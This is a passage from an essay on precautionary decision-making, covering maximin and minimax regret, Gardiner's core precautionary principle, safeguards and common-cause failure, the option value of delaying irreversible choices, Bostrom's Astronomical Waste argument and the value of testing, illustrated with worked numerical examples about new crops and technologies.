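Under maximin, the managers do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Under a rival rule, minimax regret, they measure how far each choice could fall short of the best choice, and pick the one with the smallest maximum shortfall, or regret. Doing nothing has a maximum regret of 7, if the treatment would have saved the lake. Treating the lake has a maximum regret of 5, so they treat it. Hansson thinks maximin gives the precautionary answer, since precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Their rule seems more sensible in this case, because under maximin the managers let a lake die that they might have saved. For the new technology, both rules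 lead to abstention. The maximum regret is 1,000 for using it and 100 for abstaining.

### Gardiner's core principle

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, tries to keep what is plausible in maximin by restricting its use. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006) he borrows three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice and adds a demand for realism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, people should follow maximin if:

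- they cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have only very insecure estimates;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Each condition removes a reason for ignoring maximin's advice. Without good probabilities, nobody can do the usual calculation. People who care little about the extra gains lose little by giving them up, and they have a strong reason to do so if the rejected options could end unacceptably. The requirement that outcomes be realistic excludes the case of the painkiller that ends humanity. Gardiner also offers insurance as an everyday example, in which a householder pays a premium she can afford to avoid a loss she could not bear.

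Gardiner's principle distinguishes well between different crops. A herbicide-tolerant crop might earn its seller a modest profit but also, by some credible but poorly understood route, ruin farmland across a continent. If farmers already have a good alternative, the public loses little by refusing the crop and could lose a great deal by accepting it. All the conditions hold, so the principle supports abstention. Munthe's crop, by contrast, would end serious damage from present farming. People care a lot about that gain, and the guaranteed minimum may itself be unacceptable, so the principle does not apply.

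Gardiner's precautionary principle only partly answers the complaint that every option carries some chance of disaster. It excludes fanciful disasters, but it can't help when both acting and abstaining could realistically end in catastrophe. Gardiner accepts that people will argue over whether the principle's conditions hold. He thinks disputes about climate policy are of this kind, such as those over which outcomes are unacceptable.

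An outcome can be realistic even when nobody knows how likely it is, so the two conditions are compatible. David Resnik defends a different precautionary principle, but his distinction between plausibility and probability helps explain why. Scientists can call a threat plausible because it fits what they know, or because something similar has happened before, without estimating its probability. For example, ecologists may know that related plants have invaded wild land but have no idea how often a particular plant would. People will still disagree about how similar the earlier case must be for a threat to count as plausible.

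*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures our intuitions about the central cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation together capture those intuitions better, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. The paper fairly warns against treating one rule as the essence of precaution, but it does not show that Gardiner's rule gives bad advice where its conditions hold.

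A more interesting question is why people should need to be ignorant of the probabilities at all. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a dislike of risk supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown odds. If what matters is how badly things could go, the worst case deserves extra attention even when the odds are known. The paper also allows for views on which worst cases get more weight but not all of it. As a simple illustration, suppose a decision-maker gives 5% of the weight to the worst outcome and 95% to the expected value. The technology with an expected value of 45 then scores

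0.95 × 45 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 42.75 − 50 = −7.25

and she abstains. At a weight of 4% it would score 3.2 and she would go ahead. Unlike maximin, this rule can give a technology credit for being safer. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the weight, and a single percentage point changes the decision here.

### Banning a whole class of technology

Because regulators rarely have time to argue about every product from first principles, Munthe allows them to ban whole classes of technology instead of reviewing each product. But he expects few biotechnologies to qualify, since a ban with no time limit requires known, very serious risks and little or no benefit.

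A class ban will sometimes stop a good product. If nine of ten possible crops are as bad as Agnes's, with an expected value of −120 each, and the tenth is worth +60, a perfect reviewer would approve only the tenth. But a reviewer who also approves one bad crop gets 60 − 120 = −60, which is worse than the 0 from a complete ban. Munthe accepts losing some good products because policy has to produce an acceptable result overall, even if it gets some individual cases wrong.

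The result depends heavily on how regulators define the class of technology. Munthe objects to rules that single out genetically modified organisms, because older breeding methods can cause similar long-lasting changes in nature. Regulators should define a class by what makes it dangerous, such as how far its effects could spread and whether people could reverse them. They should also apply the same standard to technologies already in use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines its class partly by purpose. States that join it give up germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, but can still use the same organisms to make vaccines.

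He also suggests looking at the benefits before the risks. If a product offers almost nothing that people can't already get, regulators can reject it without years of toxicology studies. Regulators who ban a process may also ban selling and consuming what it makes. Bans by a single country have limited effect, because many of the risks come from a technology's total use worldwide.

A ban with no end date can be worth reviewing even without new evidence about the banned technology, because the alternatives may disappear or turn out to be worse than people thought. Munthe compares this with a patient who has a grim prognosis and no effective treatment. Doctors may be right to try a poorly understood and possibly very harmful procedure that would normally be out of the question. Similarly, a crop that regulators were right to ban while harvests were good might be worth reconsidering if a new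 plant disease destroyed the alternatives.

### Ways of making an activity safer

The most reliable way to mitigate a danger is usually to remove its source, which engineers call inherently safer design. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summarized this in the 1970s as "what you don't have, can't leak". A factory that uses a poisonous chemical immediately after making it, instead of storing tonnes of it, has less to release in an accident. Plant breeders can similarly choose a species with no wild relatives in the region, so that its genes cannot spread by crossing.

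Barriers, such as sterile seed or a sealed greenhouse, contain a danger without removing it. Munthe thinks they are mostly available during early research, when scientists can still keep an organism away from complex natural systems. Gene-level techniques are often easier to confine in a laboratory than changes to a whole landscape. But barriers become less reliable at extremely small scales, as in some nanotechnology.

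Limits on scale reduce how much can go wrong at once. If farmers plant the crop on only one island, a failure may ruin the island's farmland but probably not the continent's. The limit has to cover everyone's combined use. Munthe notes that regulators who assess products one at a time miss dangers that arise from the whole pattern of use, such as weeds that become resistant after years of the same treatment.

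Monitoring makes a technology safer only if somebody can act on the results in time, so it works better when people can reverse what they have done. For instance, if seed germinated only after treatment with a particular chemical, a company could stop new plantings by withholding the chemical, but this would not remove genes that had already passed into wild plants.

### Judging the risk that remains

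The risk that remains after mitigation is called residual risk. British safety regulators expect companies to reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained what "reasonably practicable" means in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported mine roadway collapsed. An employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

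The British test is stricter than Learned Hand's formula because it in effect gives safety extra weight, though it doesn't specify how much. Hand's formula does not require a company to spend 60 on a barrier that removes an expected loss of 50. The British test does, since 60 is not grossly more than 50. If the barrier cost 500, the company could probably refuse to build it.

But a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be far too high. If the best available safeguards cut the danger of Agnes's crop from 20% to 15% and cost nothing, selling it would still be worth 85 − 150 = −65. For this reason the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, also uses upper limits. In 2001 guidance, it suggested that an industrial activity should not expose any member of the public to more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year, and it treated one in a million as broadly acceptable.

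Limits of this kind protect individuals but can fail to account for the risk of a catastrophe. If each of a town's 100,000 inhabitants faces a one-in-a-million chance of death each year, that may mean about one death every ten years, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies together. The average number of deaths is the same, but most people would regard the second danger as a different kind of problem. The same guidance therefore sets a separate limit for large accidents, under which the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should not exceed one in 5,000 a year.

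### Safeguards in the numerical example

Suppose that safeguards cut the probability of harm from the technology from 5% to 1%. They also add costs, so the benefit falls from 100 to 85. The expected value is then

0.99 × 85 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 84.15 − 10 = 74.15

The safeguards raise the technology's expected value from 45 to about 74, because they reduce the expected loss by 40 and the expected benefit by only about 11. Under the rule that gives 5% of the weight to the worst outcome, the technology's score rises from −7.25 to about 20.4. Under maximin, the company should still abstain, because the worst outcome is still −1,000. Only a safeguard that reduced the size of that loss would improve the technology's maximin score.

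The calculation depends on the 1%. If the real probability of harm with safeguards is *q*, the expected value is 85 − 1,085*q*.

| Real probability of harm with safeguards | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74.15 |
| 3.7% | about 45, the same as without safeguards |
| 5% | 30.75 |
| 7.8% | about 0, the same as abstaining |
| 10% | −23.5 |
| 20% | −132 |

The estimate could be wrong because the safeguards do not work. If they have no effect, the probability stays at 5% and the company has wasted the 15 it spent on them. The technology is still worth using, with a value of 30.75.

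The estimate could also be wrong because the technology was more dangerous than anybody thought. Suppose the probability of disaster without safeguards was really 20%, and the safeguards still prevent four disasters out of five. The probability with safeguards is then 4%, four times the estimated 1%, but the safeguards still turn a bad gamble into a reasonable one by raising the expected value from −120 to 41.6. If the safeguards are useless as well, the expected value with them is −132.

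That last possibility is especially worrying when a regulator approves something because of the safeguards and would otherwise have refused it. A regulator who suspects that the original danger is close to 20% will not license the crop without safeguards, and nobody will be exposed to it. If she licenses it because the company promises that safeguards will cut the danger to 1%, and they do nothing, the neighbours are worse off than if nobody had proposed the safeguards.

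### Why safeguards often do less than planned

Estimates of very small risks often come from multiplying the failure rates of several barriers. If each of three barriers fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from something that disables all three at once, such as a flood, a faulty batch of parts or a manager who cuts the maintenance budget. The probability that all three fail is then at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. This is 500 times the original estimate, although each barrier is as reliable as before. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind hardly helps, because the shared cause would disable that one too.

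Safety barriers are less likely to fail together if they work in different ways and different people are in charge of them. The tsunami at Fukushima in 2011 flooded backup generators and the electrical equipment connected to them, so reactors with more than one generator lost them together. At the pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984, a refrigeration system, a gas scrubber and a flare tower should each have limited a leak of poisonous gas, but the refrigeration was switched off, the flare was out of service and the scrubber did not stop the gas. The plant's neglect of safety had affected all three, although no single physical event had disabled them. Sterile seed and an empty strip of land around each field contain a crop better than two strips of land do, but the seed and the strip can both fail if the same company supplies bad seed and stops inspecting the fields.

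Safeguards can also change how people behave. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt protected took more risks and endangered pedestrians. Later research has often found a much smaller effect. In a 2003 study of American seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant evidence that drivers responded this way. Estimates of a safeguard's benefit should allow for the possibility that people will take more risks, without assuming that this always offsets the gain in safety.

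With a new technology, people are probably more likely to respond by using more of it. Suppose the 1% risk applies to one region's planting, and the safeguards make the crop seem so harmless that five regions plant it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, almost back to the original 5%. The growers also get five times the benefit, so they may accept this risk, but neighbours who share only the danger have no reason to.

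### When mitigation cannot replace abstention

Some barriers have to work for as long as the danger exists. If a barrier has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once in 50 years is about 40%. That risk is tolerable if each failure is small and people can repair the barrier afterwards. The low annual figure is misleading if a single escape would spread through an ecosystem and nobody could reverse it. In that case, a developer who cannot make the technology inherently safer or limit the damage from an escape has to abstain, unless the benefit is large enough to justify a disaster that is quite likely to happen eventually.

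Abstention may also be necessary when nobody can check whether the safeguards work. To be 95% confident that a barrier fails less than 1% of the time, engineers need about 300 realistic tests without a failure. They can run these tests on a valve, but not on a barrier whose first failure would cause the catastrophe. They might be able to test parts of the barrier or study similar systems, but they could still miss a failure common to all the parts. If the evidence leaves open a probability of harm well above what the benefit could justify, the danger remains unacceptable even with safeguards in place.

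Finally, the benefit may be too small for any realistic safeguard to help. If a crop offers a benefit of only 5 and still has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, its expected value is 4.95 − 10 = −5.05. Even a free safeguard would have to cut that chance to about 0.5% for the company to break even. If the company can't achieve this, and farmers already have a satisfactory crop, it should abstain.

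## Postponing a decision that cannot be undone

Clara has a reason to wait that Agnes does not. Agnes's crop will still be a bad gamble next year, but Clara may learn from a year of trials whether hers is worth selling. She can still sell it after the trials, but if she sells it now and it turns out to be harmful, nobody can recall it.

### The option value of waiting

Economists first worked out the value of postponing an irreversible decision in the case of wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that people can develop but cannot afterwards restore. If people will later know more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it now has an extra value, called the option value of waiting, which an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached much the same result in the same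 year. Even someone who has no dislike of risk and goes by expected value alone should take this option value into account.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest that could become farmland. Preserving the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain very valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140 either way. Let the odds be even, and let clearing the forest at once be worth 200. Someone who has to choose today between clearing it and preserving it for good will clear it, because preservation has an expected value of only 190. But someone who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it does not:

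0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230

Waiting is therefore worth 30 more than the better of the two immediate choices. Economists usually call this difference quasi-option value, because environmental economists had already used "option value" for a different quantity that depends on risk aversion.

The argument also applies to business investment. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the value of the information it expects to gain.

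### When a delay is worth its cost

Take again the technology that is worth +100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is harmful, with a 5% probability of harm. Using it now has an expected value of 45. Suppose that postponing it costs 10% of the benefit. If the delay reveals the truth, people will use the technology only if it is safe, so waiting is worth

0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 0 = 85.5

If the delay reveals nothing, they face the same gamble for a smaller prize:

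0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.5

Delaying is much better than acting now if the delay reveals the truth, but worse if it reveals nothing. The two results differ by 50, which is the expected loss that people avoid by knowing the truth.

A complete answer would justify a much longer delay. If *d* is the share of the benefit lost by waiting, waiting is worth 95 × (1 − *d*), which stays above 45 until *d* reaches 50/95, or about 53%. If each year of delay destroys a tenth of the remaining benefit, people should be willing to wait seven years for the answer, but not eight. They do not need to be sure of getting it, either. When the delay costs 10% and the research has a probability *r* of settling the question and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50*r*. This is more than 45 if *r* is above 19%. (Research that can give a wrong answer is worth less.)

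The gain from waiting also depends on how dangerous the technology looked at the start.

| Probability of harm | Using it now | Waiting for a complete answer, at a cost of 10% | Largest share of the benefit worth giving up for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 89.1 | About 10% |
| 5% | 45 | 85.5 | About 53% |
| 9.1% | 0 | 81.8 | Almost all of it |
| 20% | −120 | 72 | Almost all of it |

At 20%, the alternative to waiting is abstaining, which is worth 0, so waiting is better as long as any benefit is left. The gain from waiting is largest at about 9.1%, where using the technology and abstaining from it are equally good on the existing evidence. At 1%, waiting is hardly worthwhile, because the technology will almost certainly turn out to be safe.

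Clara's scientists put the probability of harm between 1% and 20%, and waiting is better for her than selling or abstaining across that whole range. She can therefore decide to run the trials even though she cannot settle on a single probability. But at 1%, waiting is only slightly better than selling. If the delay reduced the benefit by 15% instead of 10%, she would do better to sell at once at that probability.

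These results also depend on the harm being irreversible. Suppose Clara could recall the crop and repair the damage for a total loss of 100 instead of 1,000. Selling now would then be worth 95 − 5 = 90, more than the 85.5 from waiting, so she should start selling and watch what happens. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and every loss is in a sense irreversible. For decisions about timing, it is enough to ask what it would cost to get back to roughly where one would have been. A secondary forest on cleared land, for instance, may look just like the old one, although the OECD points out that its ecology will differ.

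### What has to happen during the delay

As Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assume that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. He calls this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for a forest, which botanists can study while it stands, but it may be false for a new technology. If weeds become resistant only after years of spraying, nobody will observe the resistance while the crop is in storage. The years of waiting are then worth 35.5 in the example, unless somebody finds another way to study the problem.

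Learning is not the only thing that can justify a delay. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* states the general condition, which is that waiting is better than acting now only if people expect to decide on better information later, or expect the action itself to become more beneficial. New safeguards can improve the action even if nobody learns anything about the original danger. The safeguards that cut the probability of harm from 5% to 1% and lowered the benefit to 85 would, after a delay that costs 10%, give

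0.99 × 76.5 − 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 65.7

This is still well above 45. If the safeguards are not ready yet, it is worth losing up to about 35% of the benefit to get them. Postponing therefore only delays the benefit unless there is a way to learn more or a plan to make the technology safer.

There is little evidence on how large the option value is in practice. The OECD cites Wesseler's estimate from 2000 that Europe would gain something by postponing genetically modified crops. It also describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. By contrast, a survey about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, implied that losing a year's chance to learn more cost respondents over 75% of what they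 would pay for the improvements. But the survey had only 158 respondents, and its questions were hypothetical. This evidence is too limited to justify assuming that the option value of an irreversible decision is either large or small.

### Why future knowledge can justify less caution now

Arrow and Fisher's result supports the idea that, in an all-or-nothing choice, the more people expect to learn, the more careful they should be in the meantime. But many dangers depend on how much of something people use, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide or litres of pesticide. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose any level of development between none and all.

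A country might use a pesticide that builds up in the soil and expect its scientists to find out within ten years how toxic the residue is. The government could then cut use sharply if the news is bad and relax if it is good. Being able to adjust makes the country better off on average, so it has less need to make sacrifices today. But its future is also more variable, because its later pesticide use will depend on what the scientists find. Just as a household may save more when its future income becomes more variable, the country may want to use less pesticide now. Which effect is stronger depends on how people value gains and losses.

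In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a general test for whether the prospect of better research should lead people to use less today. *K*(*p*) is the future cost of using one more unit today, and *p* is the set of probabilities that people assign to the possible levels of toxicity. Better research can move these probabilities further from where they started, which widens the range of beliefs people may end up with. If *K* is convex in *p* (its graph curves upwards), this wider spread raises the average future cost, and people should use less today. If *K* is concave, they should use more. In many models *K* is neither convex nor concave throughout, so the test gives no general answer.

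Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found a more usable condition for harms that accumulate. In their model, people consume an amount *c*₁ of a possibly toxic good now and *c*₂ later. A fraction *δ* of the first amount is still toxic in the second period, and each toxic unit does an unknown damage *x*. People's welfare is *u*(*c*₁) in the first period and

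*v*(*c*₂ − *x*(*δc*₁ + *c*₂))

in the second. The answer turns on two properties of *v*:

- absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, which measures how strongly people dislike risk;
- absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how strongly they respond to a riskier future by saving more.

Here *v*′, *v*″ and *v*‴ are the first, second and third derivatives of *v*. Better research in the future justifies lower consumption today only if prudence is at least twice as large as risk aversion:

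*P* ≥ 2*A*

As well as disliking risk, people must therefore be prudent enough for the greater variability of the future to matter more to them than the prospect of being better off. This condition is sufficient in some settings, such as when the risk is small or the damage can take only two values. It is also sufficient for a standard family of welfare functions, in which 1/*A* changes linearly with consumption. Gollier and colleagues show that for any function outside that family, it is possible to construct a case in which better research calls for less consumption now and another in which it calls for more.

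The condition is simpler if people have constant relative risk aversion *γ*, which means that they react in the same way to a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption, however much they consume. If *w* is the level of consumption, then *A* = *γ*/*w* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*w*. The condition *P* ≥ 2*A* reduces to *γ* + 1 ≥ 2*γ*, or *γ* ≤ 1. Empirical estimates of *γ* run from 0.1 to 100, so they do not show whether the condition holds. If the true value is above 1, the prospect of research is a reason to consume more of the suspect good now.

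Gollier and colleagues also ran simulations in which research could shift the odds from 50:50 to as much as 70:30. With *γ* = 0.5, the prospect of such research cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. Consumption fell below 2 when the toxic stock was also irreversible, meaning that people could not clean it up faster than it decays. With *γ* = 1, the prospect of learning changed consumption only in the irreversible case. With *γ* = 2, it raised consumption in the reversible case, and in the irreversible case it raised or lowered consumption depending on how much people would learn.

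Economists still disagree about how far the simple argument for caution holds. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In another survey, Gollier and Treich conclude that "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak economic basis, because too many other effects interfere.

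The disagreement matters a great deal for climate policy but much less for the release of a self-spreading organism, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice. It also concerns only whether expected research should change what people do today, which depends on the condition on prudence. A society that does not meet that condition may still have excellent reasons to use very little of a dangerous substance, simply because the substance is dangerous.

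### When delay itself does permanent damage

Waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD describes climate policy as a conflict between two irreversibilities. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover if warming turns out to be mild, while warming that happens during a delay may be impossible to reverse. In Charles Kolstad's 1996 model of the first, a society that controls its emissions today must control them at least as much later, and under that constraint precautionary cuts are no longer the best policy. Both sides of the policy dispute can therefore appeal to option value, but they can't use it alone to determine which loss is larger.

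Munthe's crop raises the same problem. Suppose present farming might cause its own irreversible loss of 1,000 during the delay, and planting the new crop at once would prevent it. Waiting for a complete answer was worth 40.5 more than acting now, but a probability of about 4% that present farming causes this loss is enough to cancel that advantage. This is close to the 5% risk from the crop itself, so a regulator who studies the crop for years without studying the farming it would replace may easily make the wrong choice.

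Delay can also close off an opportunity without causing any visible disaster. A plant disease may spread too far for a resistant variety to help, or patients may die before doctors can offer them a treatment. A steady loss of 10% a year does not describe such cases well, because almost all of the loss comes at once, when a certain date passes.

### Astronomical waste

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took the cost of delay to its extreme. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers what would be lost if humanity were slower to develop the technology to settle other star systems. Until it does so, stars burn without supporting anyone. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

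1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. Very advanced technology could draw about 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so all the stars together could run about 10³⁸ simulated human minds at a time.
4. Each century of delay therefore costs about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

Even if computers could not run human minds, and each star instead supported ten billion biological people, the loss would still be more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

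Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although the argument so far seems overwhelmingly to support speed. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Such a disaster would forfeit the whole future, while a delay loses only a small part of it, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth at least 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom therefore says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about one part in a billion.

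The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living and that it is good to create additional happy people. It also assumes that each person's welfare counts for as much in a huge population as in a small one, and that welfare in the distant future counts for about as much as welfare today. Bostrom thinks that some of these ethical premises can be relaxed, and that a view which also values friendship, character or beauty may support the same conclusion.

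He also allows for some discounting of the future, but the comparison is very sensitive to the rate. If people discount future welfare at only 1% a year and a steady stream of benefits begins after the delay, a one-year delay removes about 1% of the stream's total value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth about one year of delay instead of 10 million. Many utilitarians make a good case against discounting welfare merely because it comes later.

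Other people think morality is about making people's lives go well, and that creating extra people does no good. Bostrom considers a version of this view, in which we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to see space colonized, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That is a terrible loss, but Bostrom puts it on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it does not automatically take priority over everything else.

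The conclusion changes again if some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit, perhaps because researchers learn to stop ageing. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. A delay may mean that some of these people die of old age before they can benefit, and someone who cares mainly about existing people has to weigh those deaths against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. This is a reason for speed, and supporters of a long pause cannot answer it just by citing how many people could live in the future.

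Even someone who accepts every premise should support a delay only if it reduces existential risk overall. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from dangers that a new technology would remove. Waiting ten years then adds about one percentage point of risk, so the delay must reduce the risk from the technology itself by more than that. On Bostrom's view, a delay matters almost entirely because of its effect on total risk.

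### What a moratorium needs

On Munthe's account, a moratorium must exempt the research it depends on, regulators must reassess the technology once more is known, and they cannot justifiably extend the delay forever.

Without the exemption, a moratorium may leave everyone with the 35.5 that comes from waiting without learning. Munthe compares the situation with physics, where society allows some experiments with very serious, theoretically possible dangers, provided the shielding is good enough. He thinks it would be hard to forbid comparable biological research, though it may need considerable safety arrangements.

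He does not name a date for reassessment. He argues that regulators should judge any further delay by the same standards as the technology, since delay also has a price of precaution, which rises the longer it lasts. At the reassessment, they can renew the moratorium, switch to reviewing each use separately, or impose an indefinite ban.

Munthe would allow extensions only until the evidence about the new technology is about as good as the evidence about other technologies that regulators have already accepted for assessment. Regulators should then decide one way or the other. This sensibly avoids demanding proof of safety, but the standard may be too low for catastrophic risks. Evidence that is good enough for deciding about a new fertiliser may be far too weak for deciding about an organism that spreads by itself. A fairer comparison would be with technologies that could do similar harm.

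The numerical example gives a further reason to limit extensions, because repeated postponement can become abstention without anyone deciding to abstain. If the benefit shrinks by a tenth each year, a regulator who believes every year that a complete answer will arrive the next year will always calculate that it is better to wait one more year, however often the answer has failed to arrive. After seven such years, even a safe technology is worth less than half of what it was at the start, and using it without an answer has an expected value of about −4.6.

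A date alone does not fully protect her against this, because the research may not be finished by then. If she instead makes the end of the moratorium depend only on a finding, such as that the crop cannot breed with wild plants, it may never end if nobody pays for the study. She can avoid both problems by stating at the outset which findings would end the moratorium and when she will review it. If the findings are not in by the review, she should ask why. If bad weather delayed the start of a trial, she has a reason to extend the moratorium. If the researchers have tried everything they can think of and learned nothing, she should decide on the evidence she has.

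## Gathering information and knowing when to stop

A regulator who has set a review date must still decide which tests to require before then, and how many. In the numerical example so far, research either settles whether the technology is harmful or reveals nothing. Most real tests fall in between, catching some dangerous products, missing others and raising false alarms about safe ones.

### What evidence is worth

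The value of information is the expected value of deciding after seeing the evidence, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. The technology in the earlier example is worth +100 if safe and −1,000 if harmful, with a 5% probability of harm. Suppose a test flags 80% of harmful technologies and 10% of safe ones, and assume for now that it costs nothing.

| | Test flags it | Test passes it |
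|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is harmful and gets this result | 4% | 1% |
| Probability that it is safe and gets this result | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| Contribution to the expected value of using it | 9.5 − 40 = −30.5 | 85.5 − 10 = 75.5 |

The two contributions add up to 45, the expected value of using the technology untested. Without the test, a decision-maker has to accept both contributions or neither. With it, she can use the technology only if it passes, which raises the expected value to 75.5. The value of the information is the difference, 30.5.

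I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out his proof, which in plain steps runs as follows:

1. List the possible results of the test, exactly one of which will occur.
2. For each option and each result, work out what that result contributes to the option's expected value, as in the bottom row of the table.
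3. Someone who decides without the test must choose one option and accept its contributions under every result.
4. Someone who tests first can choose the best option separately for each result.
5. She is always free to choose what she would have chosen without the test. She therefore does at least as well under every result, and at least as well in total.

If *f*(*j*, *k*) is the contribution of result *k* to the value of option *j*, this becomes

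Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare a person who tests first to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. That government can do no worse than one that must impose a single regime everywhere, because it could choose the same regime for every state.

According to *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997), a free experiment is strictly better than none exactly when some possible outcome could change the choice. If the probability of harm were only 1%, the technology would be worth using even after the test flagged it, though only barely (9.9 − 8 = 1.9). The test would then have no value, because neither result would change the choice.

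Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. A horse may have one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything known about the race. Ayer's puzzle was why anyone should bet using the second figure if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that people who use more evidence can expect to do better. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of this answer in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

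Ayer asked about evidence people already have, while Good's proof concerns evidence they could gather. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation. A company that leaves its own trial reports unread therefore has no better excuse than one that refuses a free test.

### Paying for tests

Good's result covers only information that has no cost of any kind. Ahmed and Salow point out that nobody has to pay every accountant in town to check a tax return, or read everything on a subject before writing about it. According to Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, decision theorists of Good's school commonly accept that the supposed exceptions to his rule all involve a hidden cost of learning. On this view, once people make that cost explicit, they face an ordinary trade-off between the cost and the benefit of a better choice.

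Suppose that each test costs 10 of the original benefit, and that one failure ends the project. One test is then worth

0.95 × 0.9 × 90 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 76.95 − 10 = 66.95

This is well above the 45 from using the technology untested, but below the 85.5 from a complete answer at the same cost. The imperfect test loses 8.55 by raising false alarms about safe technologies and 10 by letting harmful ones pass.

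For *n* tests and a possible harm of *L*, the expected value is

0.95 × 0.9ⁿ × (100 − 10*n*) − 0.05 × 0.2ⁿ × *L*

| Number of tests | Expected value if the harm is 1,000 | Expected value if the harm is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | −4,905 |
| 1 | **66.95** | −923.05 |
| 2 | 59.56 | −138.44 |
| 3 | 48.08 | 8.48 |
| 4 | 37.32 | **29.40** |
| 5 | 28.03 | 26.45 |

If the harm is 1,000, a second test reduces the expected loss by 8 but the expected benefit by more than 15, so the company should stop after one test. If the harm is 100,000, the second test reduces the expected loss by 800. Running four tests is then best, and abstaining is better than going ahead after fewer than three.

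With a harm of 1,000, dropping the technology is still right after one failure and one pass, though a company may be tempted to treat that result as a draw. Using the technology would add 13.68 of expected benefit and 16 of expected loss, so the margin is small. With a harm of 100,000, going on would be plainly wrong.

The calculation for repeated tests assumes that each test independently has an 80% chance of catching a harmful technology. This is doubtful if each test is another month in the same greenhouse. Suppose one harmful crop in 100 does damage that no greenhouse test can detect. With a harm of 100,000, this undetectable harm alone adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 50, and no number of greenhouse tests makes the crop worth selling. The company would need a different kind of test, for the same reason that it would need a different kind of safety barrier.

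### Dangerous tests

Good also assumes that observing something doesn't change it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows how this assumption can fail with an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago, so his test has used up the match.

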